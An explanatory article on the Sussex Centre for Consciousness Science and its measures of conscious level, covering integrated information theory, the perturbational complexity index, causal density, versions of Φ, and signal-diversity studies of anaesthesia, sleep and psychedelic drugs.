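# Measures of consciousness and integrated information from the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science

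## What a measure of consciousness is meant to measure

A measure of consciousness is a number that researchers compute from someone's behaviour or brain activity, and that ought to rise and fall with how conscious the person is. Doctors want one for patients who cannot speak or move after a brain injury, and anaesthetists want one for use during surgery. Since the mid-2000s, a group at the University of Sussex has worked on statistical measures of how varied brain signals are and how well activity in one part of the brain predicts activity in another. Much of this work developed alongside integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, and some of it is critical of the theory.

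The Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, where the group is based, opened on 21 April 2010 as the Sackler Centre. The Dr. Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation provided part of its money, according to the University of Sussex's *A decade of consciousness science at Sussex* (2020). Critics accuse the Sackler family of setting off the American opioid crisis through its company Purdue Pharma. Wright (2019), in *Sussex fail to rule out further Sackler funding*, reported that the university would not say whether it had taken more money from the family since a £4 million gift in 2010. McBain (2022), in *Is reality a hallucination?*, wrote that the centre was due to be renamed because the foundation would provide no new funding. By 2024 the centre had its current name and had scheduled its launch event, as one of twelve new Centres of Excellence at the university, for 16 October that year.

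The Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science's *Our research* page lists Anil Seth as director and Adam Barrett as one of four deputy directors. Seth worked in California with the biologist Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who helped revive the science of consciousness, and returned to Sussex in 2006. Barrett came from string theory, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He joined Seth's laboratory in 2009 and later supervised Michael Schartner, whose doctoral work was on the diversity of brain signals. Lionel Barnett at Sussex and Pedro Mediano at Imperial College London regularly co-author the mathematical work.

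### Conscious level and conscious content

Most of the Sussex measures concern conscious level, which is how conscious a person is overall. Conscious content is what the person is conscious of, such as a toothache or the colour of a wall, and it can change every second while the level stays the same. Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2011) say in *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level* that a measure of conscious level should be high in vivid, alert wakefulness and low in dreamless sleep, coma and general anaesthesia.

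Researchers cannot check a measure of consciousness directly against consciousness itself. They have only the person's reports and behaviour, and to use these as evidence they already need some theory of how reports relate to experience. Seth, Dienes and colleagues concluded in *Measuring consciousness* (2008) that researchers have to validate a measure gradually, by building up knowledge within a theoretical framework. In practice, researchers start with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as a talking volunteer and a patient under deep anaesthesia, then apply the measure to cases that are in doubt.

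There is also a dispute over whether "level" names a single thing. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that being conscious does not come in degrees the way height does, and that overall states such as wakefulness, dreaming and sedation differ along several dimensions. The review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) describes two families of dimension that they proposed. One concerns content, which for a sedated person may be only fragmented perceptions. The other concerns function, meaning how far the contents are available for deliberate action and for report. Someone in a vivid dream has richer experience than a lightly sedated patient but can do almost nothing with it, while the patient may still be able to answer a question. There may be no answer to which of them is more conscious, but a measure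 that gave each a single number would still rank them.

This objection has little effect on the coarser use of a measure, which is to distinguish a person who has some experience from a person who has none. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, treat that yes-or-no question as prior to any distinction between levels. The objection is more serious when two plainly conscious states get different numbers, as happened in the Sussex work on psychedelic drugs. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) cites evidence that no single neural mechanism underlies the supposed levels, and adds that the question is largely independent of the debate between theories. The Sussex group has moved some way towards Bayne's position. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, suggest that several quantities might replace Φ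 (phi), the single number IIT uses to express the amount of consciousness.

### Integration and differentiation

The measures start from two features of experience. First, every experience is one whole. In an example from *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025), someone looking at a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, and the experience does not reduce to separate experiences of each side. Second, every experience rules out an enormous number of other possible experiences. In *Consciousness and complexity*, Tononi and Edelman (1998) proposed that the neural basis of experience should have matching features. It should show integration, the degree to which a system acts as one whole, and differentiation, the degree to which its parts or its successive states differ. Dynamical complexity is the presence of both.

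Two quantities from information theory help show why neither property is enough alone. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero because the outcome is certain. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. Mutual information is how much learning one outcome reduces the uncertainty about another.

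Suppose we toss two fair coins, A and B. If they are independent, seeing A doesn't help predict B, so their mutual information is zero and B's full bit of uncertainty remains. If a rigid rod joins them so that they always land alike, seeing A settles B, so their mutual information is one bit and B adds no new information. If B matches A nine times in ten, seeing A leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B. The coins then share about 0.53 bits, and each still carries some information that the other lacks. Of the three pairs, only this one is both integrated and differentiated.

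Two coins become less independent as they share more, so a larger system better shows how sharing and independence can be combined. A thousand independent coins have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but they don't form a unit, because removing half of them wouldn't change how the others fall. A thousand coins fixed to one rigid frame act as a unit, but with only two states, all heads or all tails. Between these extremes are systems whose parts constrain one another without fixing one another, and these can have a very large number of states that belong to the system as a whole. Tononi and Edelman expected the conscious brain to be a system of this kind. The arithmetic also works across time, if A is the state of one brain region now and B is the state of another region a moment later.

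Inferences from the properties of experience to the properties of brain activity may be wrong, however. The neurons that underlie seeing red are not red, and the unity of an experience does not imply that the underlying neural activity is statistically unified. As Barrett and colleagues point out, Tononi and Edelman's 1998 hypothesis did not specify a sufficient basis for consciousness, so an unconscious weather system with high dynamical complexity would not contradict it. The hypothesis was meant to explain something about creatures already known to be conscious.

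### An identity, or an explanatory correlate

Tononi went further in 2004 with the first version of IIT, which does offer a necessary and sufficient basis. Tononi and Boly begin from properties that they hold to be true of every conceivable experience. Besides existing, an experience exists for itself, is specific, is unitary, is definite (it contains what it contains, no less and no more) and has a structure. They then restate each property as a requirement on a physical system in terms of cause-effect power, the ability to "take and make a difference". A set of units that meets the requirements has a certain structure of causes and effects. The theory's central claim is an identity between the experience and this structure, which accounts for every property of the experience with no additional ingredients.

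Barrett and colleagues describe the calculation for an arbitrary patch of matter. The first step is to work out what information the patch's present state gives about its states one time-step earlier and one time-step later, assuming all states were equally likely beforehand. The second is to search through the ways of cutting the patch into parts to find how much of this information the separate parts cannot supply. That amount is the patch's system integrated information, and the patch is a substrate of consciousness only if its value exceeds that of every overlapping patch. The informational relations among the parts then make up the cause-effect structure, which determines what the experience is like, and Φ is the sum of the integrated information within that structure. All this depends on the mechanisms in the patch and its state at one moment, whereas dynamical complexity is a property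 of activity over time. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that Φ is well defined for any real physical system.

Seth's own aim has been more modest. In 2009 he proposed searching for explanatory correlates of consciousness, which are brain processes whose properties help account for properties of experience. An ordinary neural correlate only has to accompany an experience. Blood flow in some region, for example, might track consciousness perfectly but explain nothing about what experience is like. Dynamical complexity is at least a plausible explanatory correlate because, like experience, it is both integrated and differentiated.

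Barrett and colleagues call the identity claim strong IIT and the search for explanatory correlates weak IIT, following a distinction that Mediano and others drew in 2022. Under strong IIT, the quantities apply to every physical system, and one clear case of high Φ without consciousness would refute the theory, if anyone could recognise such a case. Under weak IIT, a measure can be relied on only in the kinds of situation where experiments have shown that it works. Weak IIT is much easier to defend, but it gives no reason why integrated and differentiated activity should come with any experience.

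### The perturbational complexity index

The strongest evidence for the founding idea comes from a method that Marcello Massimini's laboratory in Milan, where Barrett spent part of 2014, did much to develop. Researchers hold a magnetic coil to the head, send a brief pulse into the cortex (transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS) and record the brain's electrical response with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). In conscious people the response spreads across large regions of cortex and varies from electrode to electrode. In unconscious people it stays near the coil and varies little between electrodes.

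The perturbational complexity index (PCI) expresses this difference as a number. For each place in the cortex and each moment after the pulse, a computer records a one if activity rose significantly above its usual level and a zero if it didn't. A compression algorithm then shortens this grid of ones and zeros. The more distinct patterns the grid contains, the less it compresses and the higher the index is after scaling. A response confined to one spot produces few patterns, and so does one that sweeps through the whole cortex in unison, so a high score requires a response that is both widespread (integration) and varied (differentiation).

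Casali and colleagues, who introduced the index in 2013, found values between 0.44 and 0.67 in healthy volunteers who were awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep and under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon and propofol. In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues tested a reference group of 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured but able to communicate, and found that a cut-off of 0.31 separated every conscious case from every unconscious one. They then applied the cut-off to patients whose condition was harder to judge. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but reliable signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no such signs.

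Those nine patients are the reason for having an index, but they are also the cases in which it is hardest to check. They may be conscious people whom the bedside examination missed, or the index may have wrongly classified them as conscious, and we cannot tell which from the score.

Findings from dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia give some reason to trust brain complexity as a measure of consciousness. People under ketamine anaesthesia do not respond, and people in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, usually do not either. Both may describe experiences on waking. An index of responsiveness would be low in these states, yet Sarasso and colleagues report high brain complexity in both. Simpler measures do worse on cases like these. The brain's energy use falls in deep sleep but rises in a generalised seizure, when consciousness is also lost. Large, slow delta waves usually accompany unconsciousness,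 but they can persist in conscious people who have taken the drug atropine.

Sarasso and colleagues collected 182 human studies of many complexity measures, including PCI, and report that every study comparing the presence of consciousness with its absence confirmed that the measures were reliable. Such a clean record deserves a little suspicion, because several of the reviewers helped to create PCI and a search of published papers will tend to miss experiments that failed. The reviewers also use the absence of immediate reports, later reports and behavioural signs as their working definition of unconsciousness, so a patient who had an experience and forgot it would count as unconscious. Still, the studies used different recording methods and came from researchers with rival theories, so bias alone seems unlikely to explain why they agree so well.

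Little of this bears on strong IIT. PCI measures the diversity of an evoked response, not Φ. Barrett and colleagues judge the results equally compatible with weak IIT and, arguably, with global neuronal workspace theory, a rival theory that says consciousness depends on the brain broadcasting information widely. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* cites researchers who would separate the study of complexity measures from IIT altogether. But Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some version of IIT to start from.

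## Causal density and integrated information computed from recordings

PCI depends on a magnetic pulse to the head. The Sussex group also wanted measures that researchers could compute from ongoing activity alone, and Seth and colleagues proposed causal density and a version of integrated information suited to time series. A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the voltage at one electrode. Both measures are based on how well a system's activity at one moment predicts its activity at another, and how much of that predictability depends on interaction between the parts.

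### Granger causality and causal density

Suppose we record two brain regions, A and B. We predict B's next value from B's own past, then try again using A's past as well. If the errors shrink, A "Granger-causes" B, in a sense named after the economist Clive Granger. The usual formula compares the variance of the errors:

F(A→B) = ln (error variance using B's past ÷ error variance using both pasts)

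If A's past does not improve the prediction of B, the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero. When researchers have recordings from other regions, they include those regions' pasts in both predictions, so that A's contribution excludes information already available from a third region. Granger causality still measures prediction rather than physical causation. An unrecorded region that drives A first and B a moment later can make A look like a cause of B.

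Transfer entropy expresses the same idea as the amount by which A's past reduces our uncertainty about B's next value when we already know B's past. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that transfer entropy is half of F for signals that follow a bell curve. Researchers can therefore compute transfer entropy for these signals using ordinary linear regression.

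Causal density summarises these influences across a whole system. Seth introduced it in 2005 as the fraction of possible Granger-causal links that are statistically significant. Ten elements have 90 possible links, so 18 significant ones give a causal density of 0.2. This version counts weak and strong links equally. A weighted version from 2006 adds up the strengths of the significant links instead, though a few very strong links can then dominate the total.

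The later form of causal density, which Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) define in *Measuring Integrated Information*, has no significance test. It is the average transfer entropy over all ordered pairs of elements, given the rest of the system. This average is zero if the elements are independent, because no element's past helps to predict another. It is also zero if they behave identically, because each element's own past already contains everything that another's past could add. Causal density therefore requires both integration and differentiation, since it is above zero only when elements influence one another and also differ from one another.

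### From the 2008 version of Φ to Φ_E

IIT's own quantity, Φ, was harder to compute from a recording. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) defined a version of Φ for a system that has just entered a particular state. Like the current version, it treats all previous states as equally likely, but it measures only what the present state reveals about the past, not the future.

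Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, explain why the 2008 definition of integrated information does not work for brain recordings. The definition requires making all states equally likely, but a measured voltage varies continuously with no fixed upper or lower limit, so there is no unique way to do this. The definition also requires a Markovian system, one whose next state depends only on its present state. Brain signals usually depend on more of their past. If the next state depends on the last three, we could make all three random and independent, set the two earlier ones to zero, or randomise one and let a model of the system fill in the others. Barrett and Seth saw no obvious way to choose.

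Their solution was to replace the hypothetical past with the actual one. Φ_E, where E stands for "empirical", uses the states that the system really went through, with the frequencies they had in the recording. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a time lag, and find the mutual information between the whole system's present state and its state one lag earlier.
2. Divide the system into two parts, and find the same quantity for each part on its own.
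3. Subtract the parts' total from the whole's figure. The remainder is the effective information for that division.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and take the value at the weakest division.

If we took the smallest remainder in the last step, we would almost always pick a lopsided division and get a trivial value. Separating one element from the other seven usually loses little information, because one element doesn't carry much. Barrett and Seth, like Balduzzi and Tononi, therefore divide each remainder by a normalising factor, which for two parts is the entropy of the less variable part. They use the result to choose the division, then report that division's original remainder. The number of divisions to search also grows quickly with the size of the system, from 127 for eight elements to more than 500 million for thirty.

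Φ_E requires a stationary recording, one whose statistical properties do not drift, because the calculation pools early and late moments. For Gaussian signals it needs only variances and covariances, which are easy to estimate. For other signals it needs whole probability distributions, and recordings rarely contain enough data to estimate them. Barrett and Seth therefore introduced Φ_AR, the "auto-regressive" version, which is based on prediction error. They use linear regression to predict the past state from the present one, and measure how much better the prediction is for the whole system than for its two parts taken separately. Φ_AR equals Φ_E for Gaussian signals, and researchers can compute it for any stationary signal.

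When Barrett and Seth replaced the Gaussian noise in their simulations with exponentially distributed noise, Φ_AR barely changed. This is weak evidence that Φ_AR works on realistic signals, because the measure depends only on variances and covariances, which the new noise did not change.

The 2008 version of Φ partly reflects what a system could do, including states it never enters, whereas Φ_E reflects only what the system did during the recording. Barrett and Seth connect Φ_E's dependence on actual activity with William James's view of consciousness as a process. Φ_E also gives one value for a whole stationary stretch of activity, so equating it with consciousness would imply that conscious level stays constant throughout.

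### A worked example with two elements

Mediano, Seth and Barrett tested the measures on a system of two elements, X and Y, which can be divided in only one way. At each step, the next value of each element is 0.4X + 0.4Y plus random noise with a variance of one. The noise in X and the noise in Y may be correlated, as if some of it came from a common source, and c denotes this correlation.

For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²). The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

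The next value of the sum X + Y is 0.8 times its present value plus noise, while the next value of the difference X − Y is just noise. So only the sum carries information from one step to the next, and its correlation with its previous value is 0.8. The whole system therefore has −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats of information about its past, whatever the value of c.

Let v be the variance of each element and w their covariance. Both elements receive the same predictable input, 0.4(X + Y), whose variance is 0.32(v + w). So v = 1 + 0.32(v + w) and w = c + 0.32(v + w), and adding these gives v + w = (1 + c)/0.36. The correlation between an element and its own previous value is 0.4(v + w)/v, which is 0.588 when c is 0 and 0.785 when c is 0.9. Each element alone therefore carries 0.212 nats of information about its own past when c is 0, and 0.479 nats when c is 0.9.

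To compute causal density, we first predict Y's next value from Y alone. The error variance is v(1 − r²), which is 1.235 when c is 0 and 1.031 when c is 0.9. If we use X as well, the error variance is 1, because only the noise remains. Half the logarithm of the ratio of the first variance to the second is the transfer entropy, which is the same in both directions because the system is symmetrical.

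| Quantity, in nats | Noise correlation 0 | Noise correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the whole has about its past | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Information the two elements have separately, added up | 0.425 | 0.958 |
| Φ_E (the whole minus the sum) | 0.086 | −0.447 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.015 |

The same system shows why causal density is zero at both extremes. When we predict from Y alone, the error variance can also be written as 1 + 0.4² × u, where 0.4 is the coupling from X to Y and u is the variance in X that remains once we know Y. The second term disappears if we remove the coupling. It also disappears as c approaches 1, because X and Y become copies and u shrinks to zero.

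Φ_E behaves much worse. When c is 0.9, it is −0.447, and it is hard to say what a negative integration could mean. The value is negative because of redundancy: X and Y are so alike that either one alone has 0.479 of the 0.511 nats available. They share most of this information, and the formula subtracts it twice.

*Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation precise, using a framework first set out in the preprint *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019). Two elements, X and Y, can hold information redundantly (either one is enough), uniquely (only X has it, or only Y) or synergistically (we need both, as when checking whether two coins match). That makes four possibilities for the past and four for the future, so the total information splits into sixteen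 terms. Φ_E contains several terms for synergy and transfer, minus the term for information that is redundant in both the past and the future. If the redundant term is larger than the others combined, Φ_E is negative.

The 2025 paper's remedy is a revised measure, Φ_R, which adds the redundant term back once. The paper defines the redundancy as the smallest amount of information that either element's past provides about either element's future. In the worked example, Φ_R is 0.298 nats when c is 0 and 0.032 nats when c is 0.9. Like causal density, Φ_R falls towards zero as the elements become copies of each other.

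Standard information theory supplies only fifteen equations for the sixteen terms, so researchers have to choose among several incompatible definitions of redundancy. Mediano and colleagues repeated their analyses with a second definition. Across 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, the two versions of Φ_R had a correlation of 0.95. The exact value of Φ_R depends on the definition chosen, but the explanation for the negative values does not.

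### Eight-element networks and the weakest division

Barrett and Seth simulated networks of eight elements with independent noise. With every connection set to 0.25, Φ_E was 0.032 for a one-way chain, 0.065 for a one-way ring and 0.128 for a two-way ring. These values are roughly proportional to the number of connections that the weakest division cuts, which is one in the chain, two in the one-way ring and four in the two-way ring. A network in which every element connected weakly to every other had a Φ_E of only 0.080, even though each element received the same total input as in the two-way ring. Adding a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring barely changed Φ_E.

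Barrett and Seth then used a genetic algorithm to search for networks with higher Φ_E. Over 200 generations, it kept the highest-scoring networks and altered them at random. The best result, 0.297, came from a network with irregular connections, which fits the idea that a high score needs differentiation as well as integration. But only two of the twenty runs produced this network, and more than a fifth of single random changes to its connections cut Φ_E by at least half.

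Sampling error caused a more serious problem for one of the rings with shortcuts. Two of its divisions had nearly equal normalised values, 0.0213 and 0.0218, so a small sampling error could change which one looked weakest. But the reported value is the one before normalisation, which was 0.127 for the first division and 0.097 for the second. Of ten simulated recordings with 3,000 data points each, six gave a value near 0.127, the correct one, and four gave a value near 0.097. Longer recordings did no better. Of ten with 10,000 points each, only four gave a value near 0.127.

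Such jumps can have causes other than noise in the data. When Barrett and Seth gradually weakened one connection in another network, Φ_E changed abruptly at the point where a different division became the weakest.

According to IIT at that time, integrated information was a fundamental property of the universe, like mass or charge. Barrett and Seth thought their results counted against this. The normalisation is a convention for avoiding lopsided divisions, and a fundamental quantity should not depend on a convention or change by a quarter when two divisions nearly tie. Their measures use the normalisation rule from the 2008 version of Φ, so the objection applies to that version too.

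Barrett and Seth also pointed out that the value depends on which variables we use to describe the system. If we describe the two-element system by the sum and difference of X and Y, the new variables are independent and all 0.511 nats belong to the sum. Φ_E is then exactly zero, although nothing physical has changed. A defender of IIT could reply that some variables are privileged, perhaps the states of actual neurons. Barrett and Seth wondered whether the variables that give the highest value might be the natural ones. Either reply needs an argument for its choice of variables. Without one, integrated information may still help to explain features of consciousness, but there is little reason to think it is identical to consciousness.

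### Six measures compared

By 2018 several groups had proposed different ways to compute integrated information from time series. Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared five of these with causal density, using simulated networks in which they could vary the wiring, connection strength and noise correlation. To keep the comparison fair, they considered only divisions of each network into equal halves, which also avoided the need to normalise.

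| Measure | What it computes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_E | Information lost when we divide the system | Erratic, and negative when elements are strongly correlated |
| Integrated stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past gained when we divide the system | Mostly reflects correlated noise |
| Integrated synergy | Information about the future that only the parts together provide | Reflects integration and differentiation |
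| Decoder-based integrated information | Accuracy lost when we decode the past while ignoring links between parts | Reflects integration and differentiation |
| Geometric integrated information | Distance from the most similar system with no connections between parts | Mostly reflects connection strength |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between pairs | Reflects integration and differentiation |

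No two measures agreed throughout. In the two-element system, the three that reflect both properties (causal density, integrated synergy and the decoder-based measure) rose with stronger coupling and fell with more correlated noise. In random networks, all three were highest when the elements were moderately correlated on average, but more correlated noise raised the decoder-based measure and lowered the other two.

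The most awkward result is that, of six eight-element networks, the one-way ring scored highest on four measures and second highest on causal density and stochastic interaction. In the 2011 simulations, where every connection had the same strength, the one-way ring scored half as much as the two-way ring. In 2018 the researchers scaled each network to the same overall strength, which made each connection in the one-way ring twice as strong as those in the two-way ring.

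Still, a ring in which each element passes a weakened copy of its signal to the next does not resemble a complex brain. It scored lowest on a standard index of network complexity, which is higher for networks with tight local clusters joined by short paths. This is a bigger problem for comparing differently wired systems than for comparing one person awake and asleep, since the person's wiring stays much the same.

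In his blog post about the comparison, *Be careful what you measure*, Seth describes some of the group's measures as approximations of Φ, but Mediano and colleagues warn against treating any of them that way. Nobody has put a bound on how much the measures differ from Φ, so "proxy" is a better word.

The 2025 decomposition explains much of the disagreement, because each measure adds up a different selection of the sixteen terms. The paper gives three example systems, each made of two coins. In the first, the second coin's next value copies the first coin's present value. In the second, one coin's next value shows whether the two coins now differ. In the third, both coins land at random, except that they match next time if and only if they match now. Φ_E is exactly one bit in all three, although they work differently. Causal density is zero in the third system, because the coins' present values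 predict whether the coins will match next time but not how either coin will land.

A positive transfer entropy does not always mean that information has moved from one place to another. In recordings from 40 healthy volunteers, Mediano and colleagues found more transfer entropy from breathing to heart rate than from heart rate to breathing. Most of it was synergistic information, and the term for simple transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions.

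Φ_R has since tracked the effects of anaesthesia fairly well in real brains. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) computed it from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, in 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. Average Φ_R fell under every anaesthetic they tested except a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. It rose again when the human volunteers recovered. It also rose in macaques that the researchers woke by stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while the anaesthetic was still flowing, so the drug's presence alone cannot explain the low values.

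These figures are averages over pairs of brain regions, so they omit any integration found only among three or more. Φ_R also fell in macaques under ketamine, but macaques cannot report whether they had experiences like those people describe after ketamine. If they did, the fall in Φ_R may reflect disconnection from the outside world rather than loss of consciousness.

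## Signal diversity and the study of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin

Causal density and integrated information both depend on how well the parts of a system predict one another. Estimating them requires assumptions, such as stationarity and linearity, that real brain recordings may not meet. By 2015 Schartner, Seth and Barrett were also using a simpler measure, signal diversity, which is how varied the patterns in a recording are. Researchers can compute it without modelling how one region influences another. However, a signal can be varied even if the system producing it is not integrated.

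### Counting patterns

The group's main measure of diversity is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the same family of methods as the zip file. For a single channel, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the strength of the signal's oscillation at each moment, and its average over the segment.
2. Write a one for every moment above the average and a zero for every other moment.
3. Read the string from left to right, and cut it each time the current piece differs from all earlier pieces.
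4. Count the pieces.

The string 0000000000 splits into four patterns (0, 00, 000 and 0000), while 0100011011 splits into six (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11). The count depends on the order of the digits as well as the proportion of ones. The string 0101010101 also has five zeros and five ones, but it splits into only five patterns (0, 1, 01, 010 and 101). These gaps widen in longer strings. A string of 1,200 zeros contains 48 complete patterns, while a random string of that length contains well over a hundred.

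The researchers then divide this count by the count they get after shuffling the same digits. A random string therefore has a diversity score of about one, the maximum, which is higher than the score of any brain signal.

For several channels, they list every channel's digit at the first moment, then at the next, and so on, and count the patterns in the combined string. The count reflects variety across the brain as well as over time.

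Coalition entropy is a related measure. A coalition is the set of channels that are above their own average at a given moment. Amplitude coalition entropy is the entropy of these coalitions over time, so it is low if the same few sets keep recurring. Synchrony coalition entropy is the equivalent for sets of channels that oscillate within about an eighth of a cycle of one another. In a simulation of coupled oscillators, synchrony coalition entropy peaked at an intermediate level of synchrony, where amplitude coalition entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity both dipped slightly.

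### Propofol and sleep

In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) computed all three measures from the EEG of seven healthy people. Each measure was higher in wakefulness than under anaesthesia, and a single cut-off for each measure separated the two states in all seven people. For Lempel-Ziv complexity, the difference was large (more than 0.8 standard deviations) in six of the seven. The strength of slow delta waves separated the two states about as well, but unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, it did not distinguish mild sedation from wakefulness. The scores covered a narrow range, staying within 25% of the scores for random data even under anaesthesia.

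The results for sleep were similar. Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues (2017), in *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy. All three measures fell substantially in all ten during non-REM sleep early in the night, when sleep is usually deepest. They partly recovered in non-REM sleep later in the night, and in REM sleep they were close to their waking values. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* (2026) describes the same broad pattern across many studies, although in some of them the values for REM sleep were between those for light and deeper non-REM sleep.

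*EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (2023) reports that complexity does not seem to track dream experience, so it may follow the stage of sleep rather than what the sleeper experiences. Complexity usually falls during sleep, but *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* (2024) reports that between 30 and 45 Hz it was slightly higher in every sleep stage than in wakefulness. The fall therefore depends on which frequencies researchers analyse.

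None of these measures requires integration. As Schartner and colleagues acknowledged in the propofol study, the scores would still be high if each channel varied chaotically in isolation. They argued that this is unlikely in practice, because most of the cortex receives strong input from deeper brain structures, and its regions probably could not vary so much without interacting. This is a reasonable guess about a normal brain, but it is less secure for a brain on a drug that may change how regions interact.

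### The 2017 psychedelic study

Earlier studies had mostly compared wakefulness with states of reduced consciousness. Robin Carhart-Harris, a psychedelics researcher then at Imperial College London, had proposed that brain activity becomes more random as experience becomes more vivid, which would make it more random in psychedelic states than in ordinary wakefulness. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues tested this in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* (2017), using existing recordings of 14 people on psilocybin, 19 on ketamine and 15 on LSD. Each person also had a placebo session. The ketamine dose was too low to cause anaesthesia. Ketamine acts mainly on different receptors from LSD and psilocybin, so an effect common to all three is harder to attribute to one drug's chemistry.

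The volunteers rested with their eyes open during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers used the sensor data to estimate activity at 90 places in the brain and cut it into two-second segments of 1,200 samples each. They removed frequencies above 30 Hz, where muscle activity can contaminate the signal.

All three drugs weaken the alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation at about ten cycles per second. A strong regular rhythm makes a signal repetitive, so weakening it could increase the number of patterns even if nothing else about the signal changed. The researchers then had to rule out this explanation.

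Any recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The power spectrum gives the strength of each wave, and a wave's phase is the point in its cycle at which it starts. Randomising the phases produces an artificial signal with the same power spectrum but none of the original's other structure. As a control, the researchers divided the score for each real signal by the score for such artificial signals.

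Suppose the score rises from 0.60 on placebo to 0.66 on a drug. If the score for the artificial signals rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the ratio of the real score to the artificial one stays at 0.75, and the spectrum explains the whole increase. If the artificial score rises only to 0.84, the ratio rises to 0.79, and something else must explain part of the increase.

The table gives the percentage of people whose spectrum-corrected score was higher on the drug than on placebo. The p-values are for the group difference, before any adjustment for testing several measures.

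| Spectrum-corrected measure | Psilocybin | Ketamine | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel Lempel-Ziv complexity | 86% (p = 0.173) | 100% (p = 0.001) | 93% (p < 0.001) |
| Multi-channel Lempel-Ziv complexity | 86% (p = 0.197) | 100% (p = 0.002) | 80% (p = 0.018) |
| Amplitude coalition entropy | 71% (p = 0.428) | 89% (p = 0.008) | 73% (p = 0.093) |
| Synchrony coalition entropy | 36% (p = 0.370) | 53% (p = 0.971) | 27% (p = 0.022) |

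Single-channel complexity was the only corrected measure whose increase remained significant for both ketamine and LSD after adjustment for multiple tests. This suggests that the drugs mainly make each region's activity more varied over time, rather than making regions differ more from one another. Corrected synchrony entropy did not rise significantly under any of the drugs, and under LSD it fell in most people.

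In the abstract, Schartner and colleagues describe the increase as reliable for all three drugs. This is too strong for psilocybin, because no diversity measure differed significantly between drug and placebo, with or without the spectral correction. However, the test may have missed a real difference. The published p-values are consistent with a test that treats the drug and placebo scores as coming from different people, which is usually less sensitive than comparing each person with themselves. Single-channel complexity rose in 12 of the 14 people. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time, but this is only one of several measures. The psilocybin result is best read as suggestive.

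The spectral correction also made the effects much smaller. Before the correction, single-channel complexity rose by a large amount (more than 0.7 standard deviations) in 57% of people on psilocybin, 74% on ketamine and 93% on LSD. After it, nobody showed a rise that large. So the power spectrum can't fully explain the effects of ketamine and LSD, but it may account for much of the change.

### Diversity and reported experience

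After the drugs wore off, the volunteers rated fourteen statements about aspects of their experience, such as vivid imagination and loss of the sense of self. For psilocybin and ketamine, people whose corrected single-channel complexity rose more tended to give higher average ratings, with a correlation above 0.5. The two people whose complexity did not rise on psilocybin gave the lowest average ratings in that group. Under ketamine, the changes in diversity also correlated with ratings of loss of self and vivid imagination.

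For LSD, the only strong correlation was with a rating that volunteers gave inside the scanner. Answers to the later questions may not have correlated strongly because those questions were about the peak of the experience, and the LSD scans took place one to two hours after the peak. But the in-scanner ratings, which should have matched the scans best, showed no strong correlation for psilocybin or ketamine.

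No measure correlated consistently with the answers to any question across the three drugs. The researchers examined well over a hundred correlations without adjusting for their number, and called the results exploratory. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.5 would not be significant even as a single planned test.

### A higher level of consciousness?

Imperial's press release, *First evidence for higher state of consciousness found* by O'Hare, was bolder than the study. In it, Seth said the psychedelic state appeared as a higher level of consciousness, "but only with respect to this specific mathematical measure". The paper contains a similar caution.

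Signal diversity falls under propofol and in deep sleep, so it is a useful sign of lost consciousness. But an increase above the waking value isn't necessarily an increase in consciousness, because diversity could rise for other reasons. The theories behind these measures hold that consciousness requires both integration and differentiation, and Schartner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only diversity.

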